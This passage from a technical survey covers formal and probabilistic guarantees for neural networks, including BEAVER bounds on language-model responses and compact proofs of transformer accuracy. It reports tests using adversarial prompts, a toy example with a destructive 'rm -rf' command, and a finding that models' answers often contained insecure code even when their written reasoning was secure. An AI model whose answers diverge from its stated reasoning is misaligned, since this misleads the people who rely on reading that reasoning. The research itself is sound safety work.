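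In experiments, Bassan and colleagues found smaller explanations than the deletion algorithm did, and in much less time, even though finding a smallest explanation is normally the harder task.

People usually interpret additive models by plotting the function for each feature. These plots do not replace proofs, because they show only sampled points and can miss a narrow dip. Each plot also shows only one feature. In a credit-scoring example, a user might conclude from the plots that one feature alone secures a positive decision, even though small changes to either of two other features could reverse it.

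The guarantee takes little computation because an additive model has no interactions between features. An additive model therefore cannot compute the margin in the original example, where the effect of x1 depends on x2. If a task depends on such interactions, an additive model will be easy to explain but less accurate.

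## Bounds on how often an answer occurs, including in language models

A strict guarantee fails if even one input in the set changes the answer. This is partly why explanations for large image classifiers had to fix more than half of the pixels. A weaker guarantee only requires the answer to stay the same for at least a stated share of the inputs. It can also be used to distinguish a network that fails on a tiny part of the input set from one that fails on most of it, even though a verifier would report both as "violated". In the example, the verdict is "violated" even though the network predicts class a on 92.8% of the cube.

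### Measuring the inputs that give an answer

The preimage of an answer is the set of inputs for which the network gives that answer. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network of 20 ReLUs that assigns a car's position to one of four parking lots. The paper's quantitative property requires the network to assign at least 90% of lot 1's area to lot 1, whereas a strict property would require this for every position in the lot.

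Computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, as *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes, so PREMAP approximates it from inside and outside. It starts with the linear bounds that verifiers use. Wherever the lower bound on every margin is positive, the network is guaranteed to give the answer, and these inputs form a region with flat faces. If the region is too small, PREMAP splits the input set, as in branch and bound, and computes tighter bounds for each part. The parts don't overlap, so the volumes of the regions found in them add up to a guaranteed minimum for the preimage's volume.

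For the example network, the linear bound over the whole cube is g ≥ x3 − 0.6. This proves class a wherever x3 is above 0.6, which is 40% of the cube. Cutting the cube raises the proven share:

| Cuts | Share proved to be class a |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| x1 at 0.5 | 65% |
| x1 and x2 at 0.5 | 87.9% |
| Where x1 = x2 (ReLU phases) | 92.8%, the exact share |

Only the last row proves that class a wins on at least 90% of the cube. Even without cuts, the bound g ≤ x3 + 0.4 − x1 + x2 is negative on 3.6% of the cube. Those inputs certainly give another answer, so class a wins on at most 96.4% of the cube.

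An ordinary verifier looks for the worst input, whereas PREMAP chooses its cuts and slopes to gain as much volume as possible. It uses random samples to guide these choices, but the final bounds don't depend on the samples. Some later methods give up part of this certainty. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) defines the task as finding regions that cover a chosen fraction of the preimage's estimated volume, and also gives a probabilistic version.

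Volume treats all inputs as equally likely, which suits parking positions better than photographs, since almost all possible combinations of pixel values look like noise. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) instead bounds the probability of an output when the inputs follow a given distribution. Such bounds can be used to check, for instance, whether a network gives favourable decisions equally often to different groups of people. The paper's algorithm cut the time for several standard problems from tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

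Neither volume nor probability protects against an attacker who chooses the input. To get class b from the example network, the attacker only needs to find one point in the remaining 7.2%.

### Explanations that allow exceptions

A probabilistic sufficient explanation is a set of features S that keeps the prediction c with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random:

```
P( network predicts c, given that x agrees with v on S )  ≥  δ
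```

Here v is the original input. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) treats strict sufficient explanations as the special case δ = 1. With continuous features, δ = 1 still permits exceptions with probability zero, such as a single point. According to *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021), a lower threshold makes explanations easier for people to interpret, but they then hold for most inputs rather than all.

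The table gives the probability of class a when some features are fixed at their values in (0.5, 0.5, 1). The features x1 and x2 are uniform between 0 and 1 in both columns.

| Features held | x3 uniform | x3 is 0 or 1, equally often |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 82% |
| x1 | 99% | 90% |
| x2 | 99% | 90% |
| x3 | 100% | 100% |
| x1 and x2 | 100% | 100% |

With x3 uniform, the explanation {x2} fails as a strict guarantee but passes at a 95% threshold. At 90%, no feature needs to be fixed. In the second column, {x2} fails at 95% and passes at 90%. The network is the same in both columns, so an explanation of this kind is incomplete without its threshold and distribution.

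An empty explanation at 90% mostly reflects how common the answer is. If a spam filter passes 95% of all emails, every email it passes has an empty explanation at a 95% threshold. A useful threshold therefore has to be well above the answer's overall frequency. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also defines a global version, which averages the probability over all inputs instead of explaining one. Under this version, the empty set scores only 86.6% in the example with uniform features, because inputs of class b would keep their answer 7.2% of the time.

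Allowing exceptions also breaks the deletion algorithm. Under a strict guarantee, fixing another feature can never do harm, but here it can. At the input (1, 0.5, 1), holding x1 at 1 lowers the probability of class a from 92.8% to 82%, because an extreme x1 makes a large gap between x1 and x2 more likely. With a threshold of 90% and uniform features, one pass through x3, x2 and x1 would go as follows:

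```
free x3 (90%)    hold x2 (82%)    free x1 (99%)      {x2}
```

The result isn't minimal, since the empty set also passes. Finding a smallest explanation is even harder. For models written as logical circuits, it is NP^PP-hard, which roughly means that a program has to search through sets of features and solve a counting problem to check each one.

Anchors, the sampling method from earlier comparisons, is designed to find explanations of this probabilistic kind. Bassan and colleagues tested whether its explanations were strictly sufficient, which is a stricter standard than the method is designed to meet. An explanation can fail that test and still hold for 95% of inputs, although sampling can only estimate the share.

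### Why language models need a different guarantee

A language model takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write a response, a program usually draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

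Two runs of a language model on the same prompt can give different answers. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the program excludes unlikely tokens, the output set contains every possible text and is nearly useless as a description. The total probability of acceptable responses is more informative.

Boxes around an input also work poorly for text, because words can't change by small amounts the way pixel values can. A verifier could put a box around the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model, but most points in that box would not correspond to any text, and a paraphrase of the prompt could lie far outside it. Even small transformers are hard to verify over such boxes, as the 2026 competition showed.

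### BEAVER

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, December 2025) avoids both problems by fixing a single prompt and bounding the probability that the response meets a constraint. It runs the model normally on each partial response, so it doesn't need to approximate the network's layers. The uncertainty comes only from responses it hasn't explored.

BEAVER keeps a tree of partial responses with their probabilities and repeatedly takes the most probable response left. If that response is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model on it once and adds every possible next token as a branch. If it is complete, BEAVER checks it against the constraint. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed.

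Suresh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files. A response violates the constraint if it deletes files, changes permissions or touches the password file. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has settled four responses:

| Response | Probability | Verdict | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | Acceptable | 0.30 | 1.00 |
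| `ls` | 0.18 | Acceptable | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | Acceptable | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | Violation | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The remaining 0.33 belongs to branches that BEAVER has not resolved. The constraint is prefix-closed, which means that once a partial response violates it, every continuation does too. BEAVER could therefore reject every response that starts with the delete command (0.12) or the permissions command (0.05) as soon as that token appears. This would save three runs and lower the upper bound to 0.83.

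The program stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, which was 0.08 in this case. Suresh and colleagues prove that no method that explores one partial response per run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs. But the tolerance limits each branch separately, and many small branches can add up to a large total probability. In a test on toxic text with Qwen2.5-14B, the search reached a tolerance of 0.001 on all 300 prompts, yet the lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable response averaged 0.4% and 39.4%.

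The first experiments covered mathematics, leaked email addresses and insecure code, with 100 runs of the model per problem. On 100 word problems, BEAVER bounded Llama-3.3-70B's average probability of a correct answer between 43.5% and 45.4%, and Qwen3-30B's between 40.4% and 42.6%. These intervals don't overlap, so Llama is provably better than Qwen3-30B on this set. Suresh and colleagues rank all four models by their lower bounds, but the evidence doesn't fully support that ranking, because Qwen2.5-14B's average could be as high as 43.9%, above Llama's lower bound of 43.5%.

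A 2026 revision tested five models on prompts with added instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. It counted a prompt as risky if the bounds prove that more than 10% of the probability falls on violations, safe if they prove that at least about 90% falls on acceptable responses, and open otherwise. Each cell gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts out of 300.

| Model | Insecure code | Toxic text |
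|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. Because the prompts were randomly sampled from a larger collection, the results also extend to the prompts that weren't tested. With 95% confidence, at least 27% of the prompts in the insecure-code collection are risky for every model. The results for the tested prompts are proven, so the confidence level applies only to generalizing from the sample to the collection.

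On toxic text, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. This comparison overstates BEAVER's advantage, because the sampling method only adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses it has drawn and ignores how often violations occur among its samples. The budget of 2,500 model runs is enough for at least 78 responses of 32 tokens. If half of these were toxic, a standard confidence interval would put the true rate well above 10%. BEAVER's main advantage is that, unlike a confidence interval, its verdict on a prompt can't be wrong by chance.

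The method needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model that returns only text. The guarantee assumes that responses follow the model's unmodified probabilities, and it depends on the accuracy of the program that checks the constraint. Response length is the tightest restriction because the number of branches grows quickly with it. The tests used responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two.

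### Other bounds on generated text

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree for harmful responses. They compare the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, then start with the branches whose activity resembles that of the harmful group. If this resemblance is a poor guide, the search finds less, but the total probability of the harmful responses it finds is still a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful response.

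In one test on a model with 3 billion parameters, about 1,000 tokens of ordinary sampling produced no harmful response, which put the probability of one below 5.2% with 95% confidence. The guided search proved that the probability was at least 0.00004%, leaving a range of five orders of magnitude. Nazeri and colleagues take the harmful responses they found as evidence that the model can't be certified as safe. But the size of the lower bound matters more than its existence, because a model that gives every token some probability will have a lower bound above zero for almost any harm. Some of their bounds were below 10^−30, too small to matter in practice.

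In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) cut every branch whose next token had a probability below 0.5% from the tree of possible outputs, then analysed the remaining tree with a standard model checker. They studied a small model that plans the manufacturing steps for a part. It has only 7,840 possible inputs, so they could examine thousands individually. One version gave the correct plan for every test part when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled tokens instead, the analysis could guarantee only a 90.7% probability, on average, of a complete, well-formed plan.

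The analysis didn't follow the branches that hold the remaining 9.3% of the probability, and some of those may lead to good plans. This gap matters most for rare faults. In models trained on at least 10% of the data, no retained plan put the manufacturing phases in the wrong order, but Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded branches might contain such plans. More training data greatly strengthened the guarantee of correct ordering. When the model trained on 10% of the data, the analysis proved that 25.2% of test parts had at least a 90% chance of getting a correctly ordered plan. With 30% of the data, that share rose to 97.1%.

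*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a way to test a model's whole output distribution. The test compares samples from the model with a much simpler reference model and decides, with a stated confidence, whether the two distributions are close. The number of samples it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts, so the test is practical only for short texts over small vocabularies.

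### Estimates of rare outputs

Some failures are too rare for these searches or for ordinary sampling to find. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). In their setting, the model always chooses its most probable token, so only the input is random. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes the model produce a particular token, when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

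*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains the two main approaches to estimating how often a model produces a rare token, and their weaknesses. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias introduced by the search. If it finds no such inputs, its estimate is zero. The other approach records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts across records to turn n records into n² artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent, and when they aren't, the estimates tend to be too high.

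In Wu and Hilton's results for small transformers, importance sampling had the lower average error. Parulekar and Liu object that the comparison first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a million could be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Their method had less bias than the recombination method on models with one and four layers, but its accuracy is limited by how well it fits a description of the model's internal activity.

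None of these estimates comes with a proof, so an estimate of one in a million could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction without any sign of it. The lower bounds of Nazeri and colleagues are certain but may be far too low. An estimate is often more useful for deciding where to look for failures, but neither an estimate nor a lower bound is enough to rule them out.

### Conformal prediction

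Conformal prediction, unlike the methods above, gives a guarantee about correct answers. It uses labelled examples to turn a model's scores into a set of candidate answers. Suppose the set should contain the true class at least 90% of the time, and there are 99 labelled examples. For each example, the user computes an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true class. The 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off, and the candidate set for a new input contains every class whose error score is no higher. The true class will be in the set at least 90% of the time, provided that the new input comes from the same source as the examples. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model produces larger sets.

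That 90% is an average over cases. If nine out of ten patients have a common condition that the sets always include, the guarantee holds even if the sets miss the true diagnosis for every other patient. One of those other patients would be badly misled by reading "90% coverage" as the chance that their own set is right. As Spieker and colleagues point out, the method also treats the model as a black box. It uses only the model's scores, so it can't explain how the model produced them.

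### What a probability explains about one answer

A bound on the output probability shows someone reading a single generated answer how typical that answer is. If at least 99% of a model's responses to a prompt recommend the same treatment, a reader who sees that recommendation didn't get it through an unlikely random draw. If 60% do, the reader saw it partly because of the random draw, and no feature of the prompt explains that part. The probability doesn't show which words in the prompt mattered or whether the recommendation is sound.

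Comparing bounds for different prompts can show that part of a prompt affects the answer. If the probability of a recommendation is at least 90% with a certain sentence in the prompt and at most 40% without it, the sentence provably makes a difference. Comparing output sets while different features vary gives the same kind of evidence. Both methods show an effect on the answer but not the computation that produces it.

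The revised version of *BEAVER* tests whether language models' answers follow from the reasoning they write out first. Suresh and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten coding prompts from two models, then bounded the probability that the answer that came next would contain insecure code. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

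These cases are labeled unfaithful, but "risky" only requires a probability of insecure code above 10%. A model that copied its secure draft 85% of the time and wrote insecure code the rest of the time would count as unfaithful, even though its answer usually followed its reasoning. Still, the result proves that secure reasoning often leaves a substantial chance of an insecure answer, so checking the reasoning alone doesn't ensure that the code is secure.

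## Proofs that depend on a network's internal computation

Output sets can't show how a network computes its outputs, so some researchers study its internal computation. They use an account of its mechanism to shorten a proof, or prove that a few of its components behave like the whole network.

### One function, two mechanisms

The example network computes logit b as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). A second network could compute it as

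```
b = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)
```

For features between 0 and 1, the last two ReLUs leave x1 and x2 unchanged, so b is again |x1 − x2|. Over any input set in the cube, the two networks have the same output set and the same sufficient explanations. But the first network computes the difference in each direction with a separate neuron, while the second starts from x2 − x1 and reverses the sign if the result is negative.

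Changing a neuron shows the difference between the two networks. At (1, 0, 1), forcing ReLU(x1 − x2) to zero lowers b from 1 to 0 in the first network and from 1 to −1 in the second. They also disagree outside the cube. When x1 is −1 and x2 is 0, b is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

Trained networks can differ in the same way. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers that add two numbers a and b and return the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found two algorithms for this task, which they named "clock" and "pizza". Each gives a possible answer c a logit made up of terms like these, for several values of k:

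```
clock:   cos(k(a + b − c))
pizza:   |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))
```

Both terms are largest at the right answer, so the predictions can't show which algorithm a network uses. The logits can also suggest the wrong algorithm. In one network whose main computation follows the pizza algorithm, the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the logits and the pizza formula for 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second signal in each neuron, which compensates when the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| is close to zero.

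### Compact proofs for a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of how a network computes its output to shorten a proof about its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 17 million possible sequences.

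Each transformer has a single attention head and no ReLU layer. The head gives each of the four numbers a score, which softmax converts into a weight. Each number then contributes to the logits in proportion to its weight. The last number can also affect the logits through a path that bypasses the head.

Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism in one transformer and confirmed it by measurement in all 151. A number's attention score rises with its size and hardly depends on its position or on the last number in the sequence. Each increase of 1 in the number adds about 1.24 to its score, which multiplies its weight by 3.4. In the sequence 3, 11, 10, 7, the number 11 gets 77% of the weight and 10 gets 22%. The number 11 would still get 53% if the other three numbers were all 10. Each number mainly raises its own logit, so the head in effect copies the largest number. The direct path contributes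 almost nothing.

To use this in a proof, they wrote programs that read a transformer's weights and return a lower bound on its accuracy. The proof consists of a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights, together with a record of the program's run. They measured the proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run. Where the account of the mechanism leaves something unspecified, the program uses the worst case for accuracy. The bound is therefore valid even if the account is mistaken, though it may be weak.

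They compared 102 such strategies. The table gives averages for some of them, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
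| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention table | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

The brute-force proof runs the transformer on every sequence, which requires no knowledge of how it works.

The cubic proof uses the way attention combines the numbers. Whether a wrong answer can win depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. Replacing several numbers with copies of whichever one most favours the wrong answer can only shift the sum toward that answer. The program can therefore cover the sequence 5, 9, 20, 12 by checking only sequences that contain 20, end in 12 and include at most one of 5 and 9. It also assumes the least favourable order, which barely affects the result because position hardly matters. The work grows with the cube of the number of possible input numbers, and the proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

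The other 100 strategies are sub-cubic, meaning they avoid going through every combination of three numbers. To do this, they rely on more of the mechanism. Small numbers get little weight, so the program can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst-case contribution for the whole group. Some strategies also simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it could attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so one list of 64 scores and a bound on the error can replace the table.

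Each of these worst-case assumptions ignores which values occur together, as interval bounds did in the example network. The averaging trick recovers some of the lost precision. Suppose the program needs a lower bound on the sum of 10y and −10y + e, where y is 0 or 1 and e is between −0.1 and 0.1. Bounding the two terms separately gives −10.1. The trick moves the average of the second term, −10y, into the first term, where it cancels 10y. Only e remains, so the bound becomes −0.1, which is the true minimum.

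### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

The unexplained dimensions of a proof are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour completely, if the structure the proof assumes were exact. Suppose x1 and x2 in the example network can each take 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A full table of logit b then has 121 entries. Knowing that b depends only on x1 − x2 reduces the table to 21 entries, and knowing that the sign of the difference doesn't matter reduces it to 11.

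For the transformers, a full table has 64^5, or 2^30, entries, one for each combination of a sequence and a possible answer. The cubic proof treats the attention scores, the contributions and the direct path separately, so it uses three 64-by-64 tables and two much smaller ones for position, with about 2^14 numbers in total.

Across the strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Most of this trend comes from the large differences between brute-force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, simplifying the attention table reduces the number of unexplained dimensions but makes the proof slightly longer.

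### Small errors that compound

The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. Calculating the whole table and then simplifying it leaves only a small error. An even shorter proof would simplify each matrix without multiplying them together, but it would have to bound how the separate errors combine. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing about accuracy.

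The worst-case total of many small errors can be much larger than the typical total. If 10,000 errors are each 0.1 or −0.1 at random, their total is typically about 10 in size but could be as large as 1,000. A proof has to allow for 1,000 unless something rules it out. Calculating the actual total would remove this uncertainty, but the shorter proof is meant to avoid that calculation.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical errors. This could make the method practical for larger models, but the result would no longer be a proof.

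### Modular addition and permutations

The transformers that Yip and colleagues studied also have a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Each transformer represents a and b as points on a circle and averages them, which gives a point at the angle k(a + b)/2, but scoring the possible answers requires the angle k(a + b). Earlier researchers had run the ReLU layer on every input and found that it doubles the angle.

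Yip and colleagues found that the layer does this by numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve with rectangles. The integral is

```
∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ  =  (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c))
```

where φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, at an angle φ fixed by its weights. These angles are spread roughly evenly, so the sum of the rectangles is close to the integral.

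Yip and colleagues used this account to bound the layer's error without running the layer on every pair of inputs. In the main network, the proven bound on the relative error was between 48% and 70%, depending on k, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. They count any bound below 100% as informative, but in tests on further networks a naive argument gave a bound of 85%. The bound covers only this step, so it does not prove that the network's answers are right.

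The second follow-up concerned a disagreement between two groups of researchers about how networks combine two permutations (reorderings) of a set of objects. One group concluded that the networks multiply matrices that represent the permutations, and the other that each neuron helps detect whether the result belongs to a particular set, such as all permutations that move the first object to second place. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The neurons work with small sets of vectors, and each permutation only rearranges the vectors within each set.

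To test this account, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that follows it exactly, then checked whether the trained network was close enough to give the same answers. The example network can illustrate the method. Suppose training had left its weights slightly uneven:

```
trained:     b = 1.02·ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.97·ReLU(x2 − x1)
idealised:   b = |x1 − x2|
```

With x3 fixed at 1, the idealised margin is at least 0.4. The two versions of b differ by at most 0.03, so the trained network's margin is at least 0.37. The idealised permutation network is symmetrical enough that one run establishes its margin for all 14,400 pairs of permutations of five objects.

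Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force, and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. For about half of the networks, it proved nothing. Inspection then showed that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the account, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons it requires. For the other 55, the average proven accuracy was 91.7%. The failed proofs therefore helped the researchers find networks they did not yet understand.

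A proof based on the second group's account gave a bound of 0% for every network. That group had supported its account by altering parts of the network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated these interventions on a network that the account can't describe, so the interventions were weak evidence for the account. But the 0% bound is only weak evidence against it, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

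### Proof length as a measure of understanding

These studies treat a short proof with a tight bound as a sign that researchers understand the network. This is plausible because a program that can't check every case has to exploit some regularity in the network. Gross and colleagues found some support for this in their transformers, where proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds when the simplified attention table fitted the transformer better. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, this fit explained 41% of the variation in the bounds.

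Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared several methods for explaining networks against standards from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these standards into account. Jaburi also worked on the permutation study.

Their framework also gives reasons to doubt that length alone measures understanding. Simplicity is one of their standards, but they distinguish several measures of it, including the number of things an explanation assumes and the length of its description. These measures can rank explanations differently, and the number of operations is yet another measure. "Try every input" is the shortest strategy to describe but takes by far the longest to run. The sub-cubic programs run quickly but need a long mathematical argument, which contains most of the explanation for a human reader. Gross and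 colleagues leave this argument out of the proof's length because it is small compared with the model's weights.

A better proof technique can also improve a bound without new knowledge of the network. The averaging trick raised the proven accuracy from 35% to 70% with about the same number of operations and unexplained dimensions. The trick does rely on knowing that some parts of the transformer barely vary, but the count of unexplained dimensions doesn't reflect this knowledge.

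Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that predict new observations and appeal to general principles. A proof about one set of weights does not have to do either. The mechanism for finding the largest number does have predictive value, since Gross and colleagues worked it out in one transformer and then found it in all the others. That is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the length of any single proof. They acknowledge that the proofs themselves led to no qualitatively new insights.

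Proof length is most informative when two accounts describe the same network and the shorter proof gives at least as tight a bound. If tightness were ignored, the trivial proof that accuracy can't be below zero would rank best because it is the shortest.

### Which neurons a robustness proof needs

Ordinary verifiers prove robustness without explaining how the network works, but their proofs can still reveal something about it. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the neurons in the last hidden layer that are needed for such a proof. They removed neurons by cutting their connections to the output, starting with those that could affect the margin least, and checked that the verifier could still prove the prediction robust. In one network that classifies digits, fewer than six of the layer's 1,000 neurons were enough on average.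 In a CIFAR-10 network, about ten of 100 were enough.

These numbers probably make the proofs look simpler than they are, because removing a neuron changes the network. In the example with x3 fixed at 1, the margin is 1.4 minus the two ReLUs. Removing both raises the margin to 1.4 and makes the proof easier, even though they are the only neurons that can lower it. A stricter test would keep each neuron and let it take any value in its range.

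Banerjee and colleagues then used gradients, averaged over 100 random images from the input set, to find which pixels affect the most important neuron. In networks with standard training, many of these pixels were in the background. In networks trained to be easy to verify, most of the background had little effect on the neuron, but so did parts of the object. The gradient maps were clearest for networks whose training combined verification with adversarial examples.

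The pictures suggest that two networks can be equally robust on an image for different reasons, but the evidence is informal because the researchers judged the pictures by eye and the gradients come with no guarantee. The background is also sometimes relevant, as VeriX's explanations of digits showed.

The choice of verifier mattered little in the cases compared. An interval method and a more precise zonotope method agreed on the most important neuron in at least 97% of cases. But this comparison left out the networks with standard training, because the interval method could prove few of their predictions robust.

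### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. They usually test it by fixing every other component at a constant, such as zero, and comparing the outputs on a sample of inputs. Replacing values in this way is called patching.

A sample can miss failures even in the example network. At (0.9, 0.2, 1), x1 is larger than x2, so ReLU(x2 − x1) is zero and the circuit can leave that neuron out. The circuit remains exact if each feature changes by at most 0.1, but with changes of up to 0.4, the neuron can reach 0.1. If the allowed error in the circuit's logits is 0.05, the circuit fails on about 0.4% of this larger input set, and a test on 100 random inputs would miss the problem about two times in three.

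In the second network from the start of this section, setting any of the three neurons to zero changes b by at least 0.1, even when the features change by no more than 0.1. The two networks therefore need different circuits, although their output sets are identical.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a proof instead of the sample. They join the network and the circuit into a larger network that gives both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their logits. Their algorithm works like the deletion algorithm for features, removing each component if the verifier can prove that the difference stays within a chosen tolerance.

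The table compares the resulting circuits with those found by testing samples. The components are single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. TaxiNet contains images for guiding a taxiing aircraft.

| Data | Components, sampling | Components, proof | Sampled circuits valid on the whole input set | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
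| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

Sampling found circuits in less than a second, but most of them did not match the network throughout the input set. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, and all of them matched the network throughout the set by construction.

Setting the removed components to constants is also a problem, because they might never take those values in normal use. A second guarantee therefore must hold when they take any combination of values that some input in a chosen set produces. Circuits found by patching with zeros or averages met this guarantee only 33% to 63% of the time.

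Neither guarantee makes the circuit unique. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with six components, whose outputs it combines with XOR (which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1):

```
v1 = x2     v2 = v3 = x1     v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2     v6 = 0
```

The x1 terms cancel, so the network always returns x2. The circuit {v1} reproduces this exactly, but so does {v2, v4}, which shares no components with it. Someone who saw only the second circuit might think x1 affects the output. Removing components one at a time can also stop too early. Removing any single component from {v1, v2, v3} changes the output, even though v1 alone is enough.

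Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, including that both guarantees are required together. Adding components then never invalidates a circuit, so one pass of the algorithm ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. The proof doesn't show what the remaining components compute, so a person has to interpret the 19 filters of a typical CIFAR-10 circuit by other means.

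### Reaching larger models

The compact proofs cover networks with a single layer of attention or ReLU neurons, and the proven circuits come from small image networks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle for compact proofs is that researchers have had to write each one by hand. The paper explores deriving them from a crosscoder, a second model trained to describe the original network's internal activity using only a few active features at a time.

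A more modest aim is to prove individual statements about a network's internal activity without having to explain the whole model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propagate sets related to zonotopes through transformer layers. They can then certify, for example, that the same few tokens receive the most attention for every input in a small region, which extends an observation about one input to nearby inputs.

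The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from seeking a complete account of how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully, which has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, although these translations aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier.

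Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, which argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, it would remove one obstacle to compact proofs, but the proofs would still need a bound on how small errors combine across many layers. Gross and colleagues could not find a useful bound of this kind even for the matrices within a single attention head.

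## What a guarantee tells a person who asks why

Suppose a bank uses the example network to decide on loans. Let x1 be the applicant's income, x2 their regular spending and x3 their existing debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Class a is refusal and class b is approval. The network refuses an applicant at (0.5, 0.5, 1), who asks why. The table lists five things the question could mean.

| What the applicant may want to know | What a guarantee can establish | In the example |
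|---|---|---|
| What would have changed the answer? | Which features could have changed it and which could not | Debt together with income or spending, but no feature alone |
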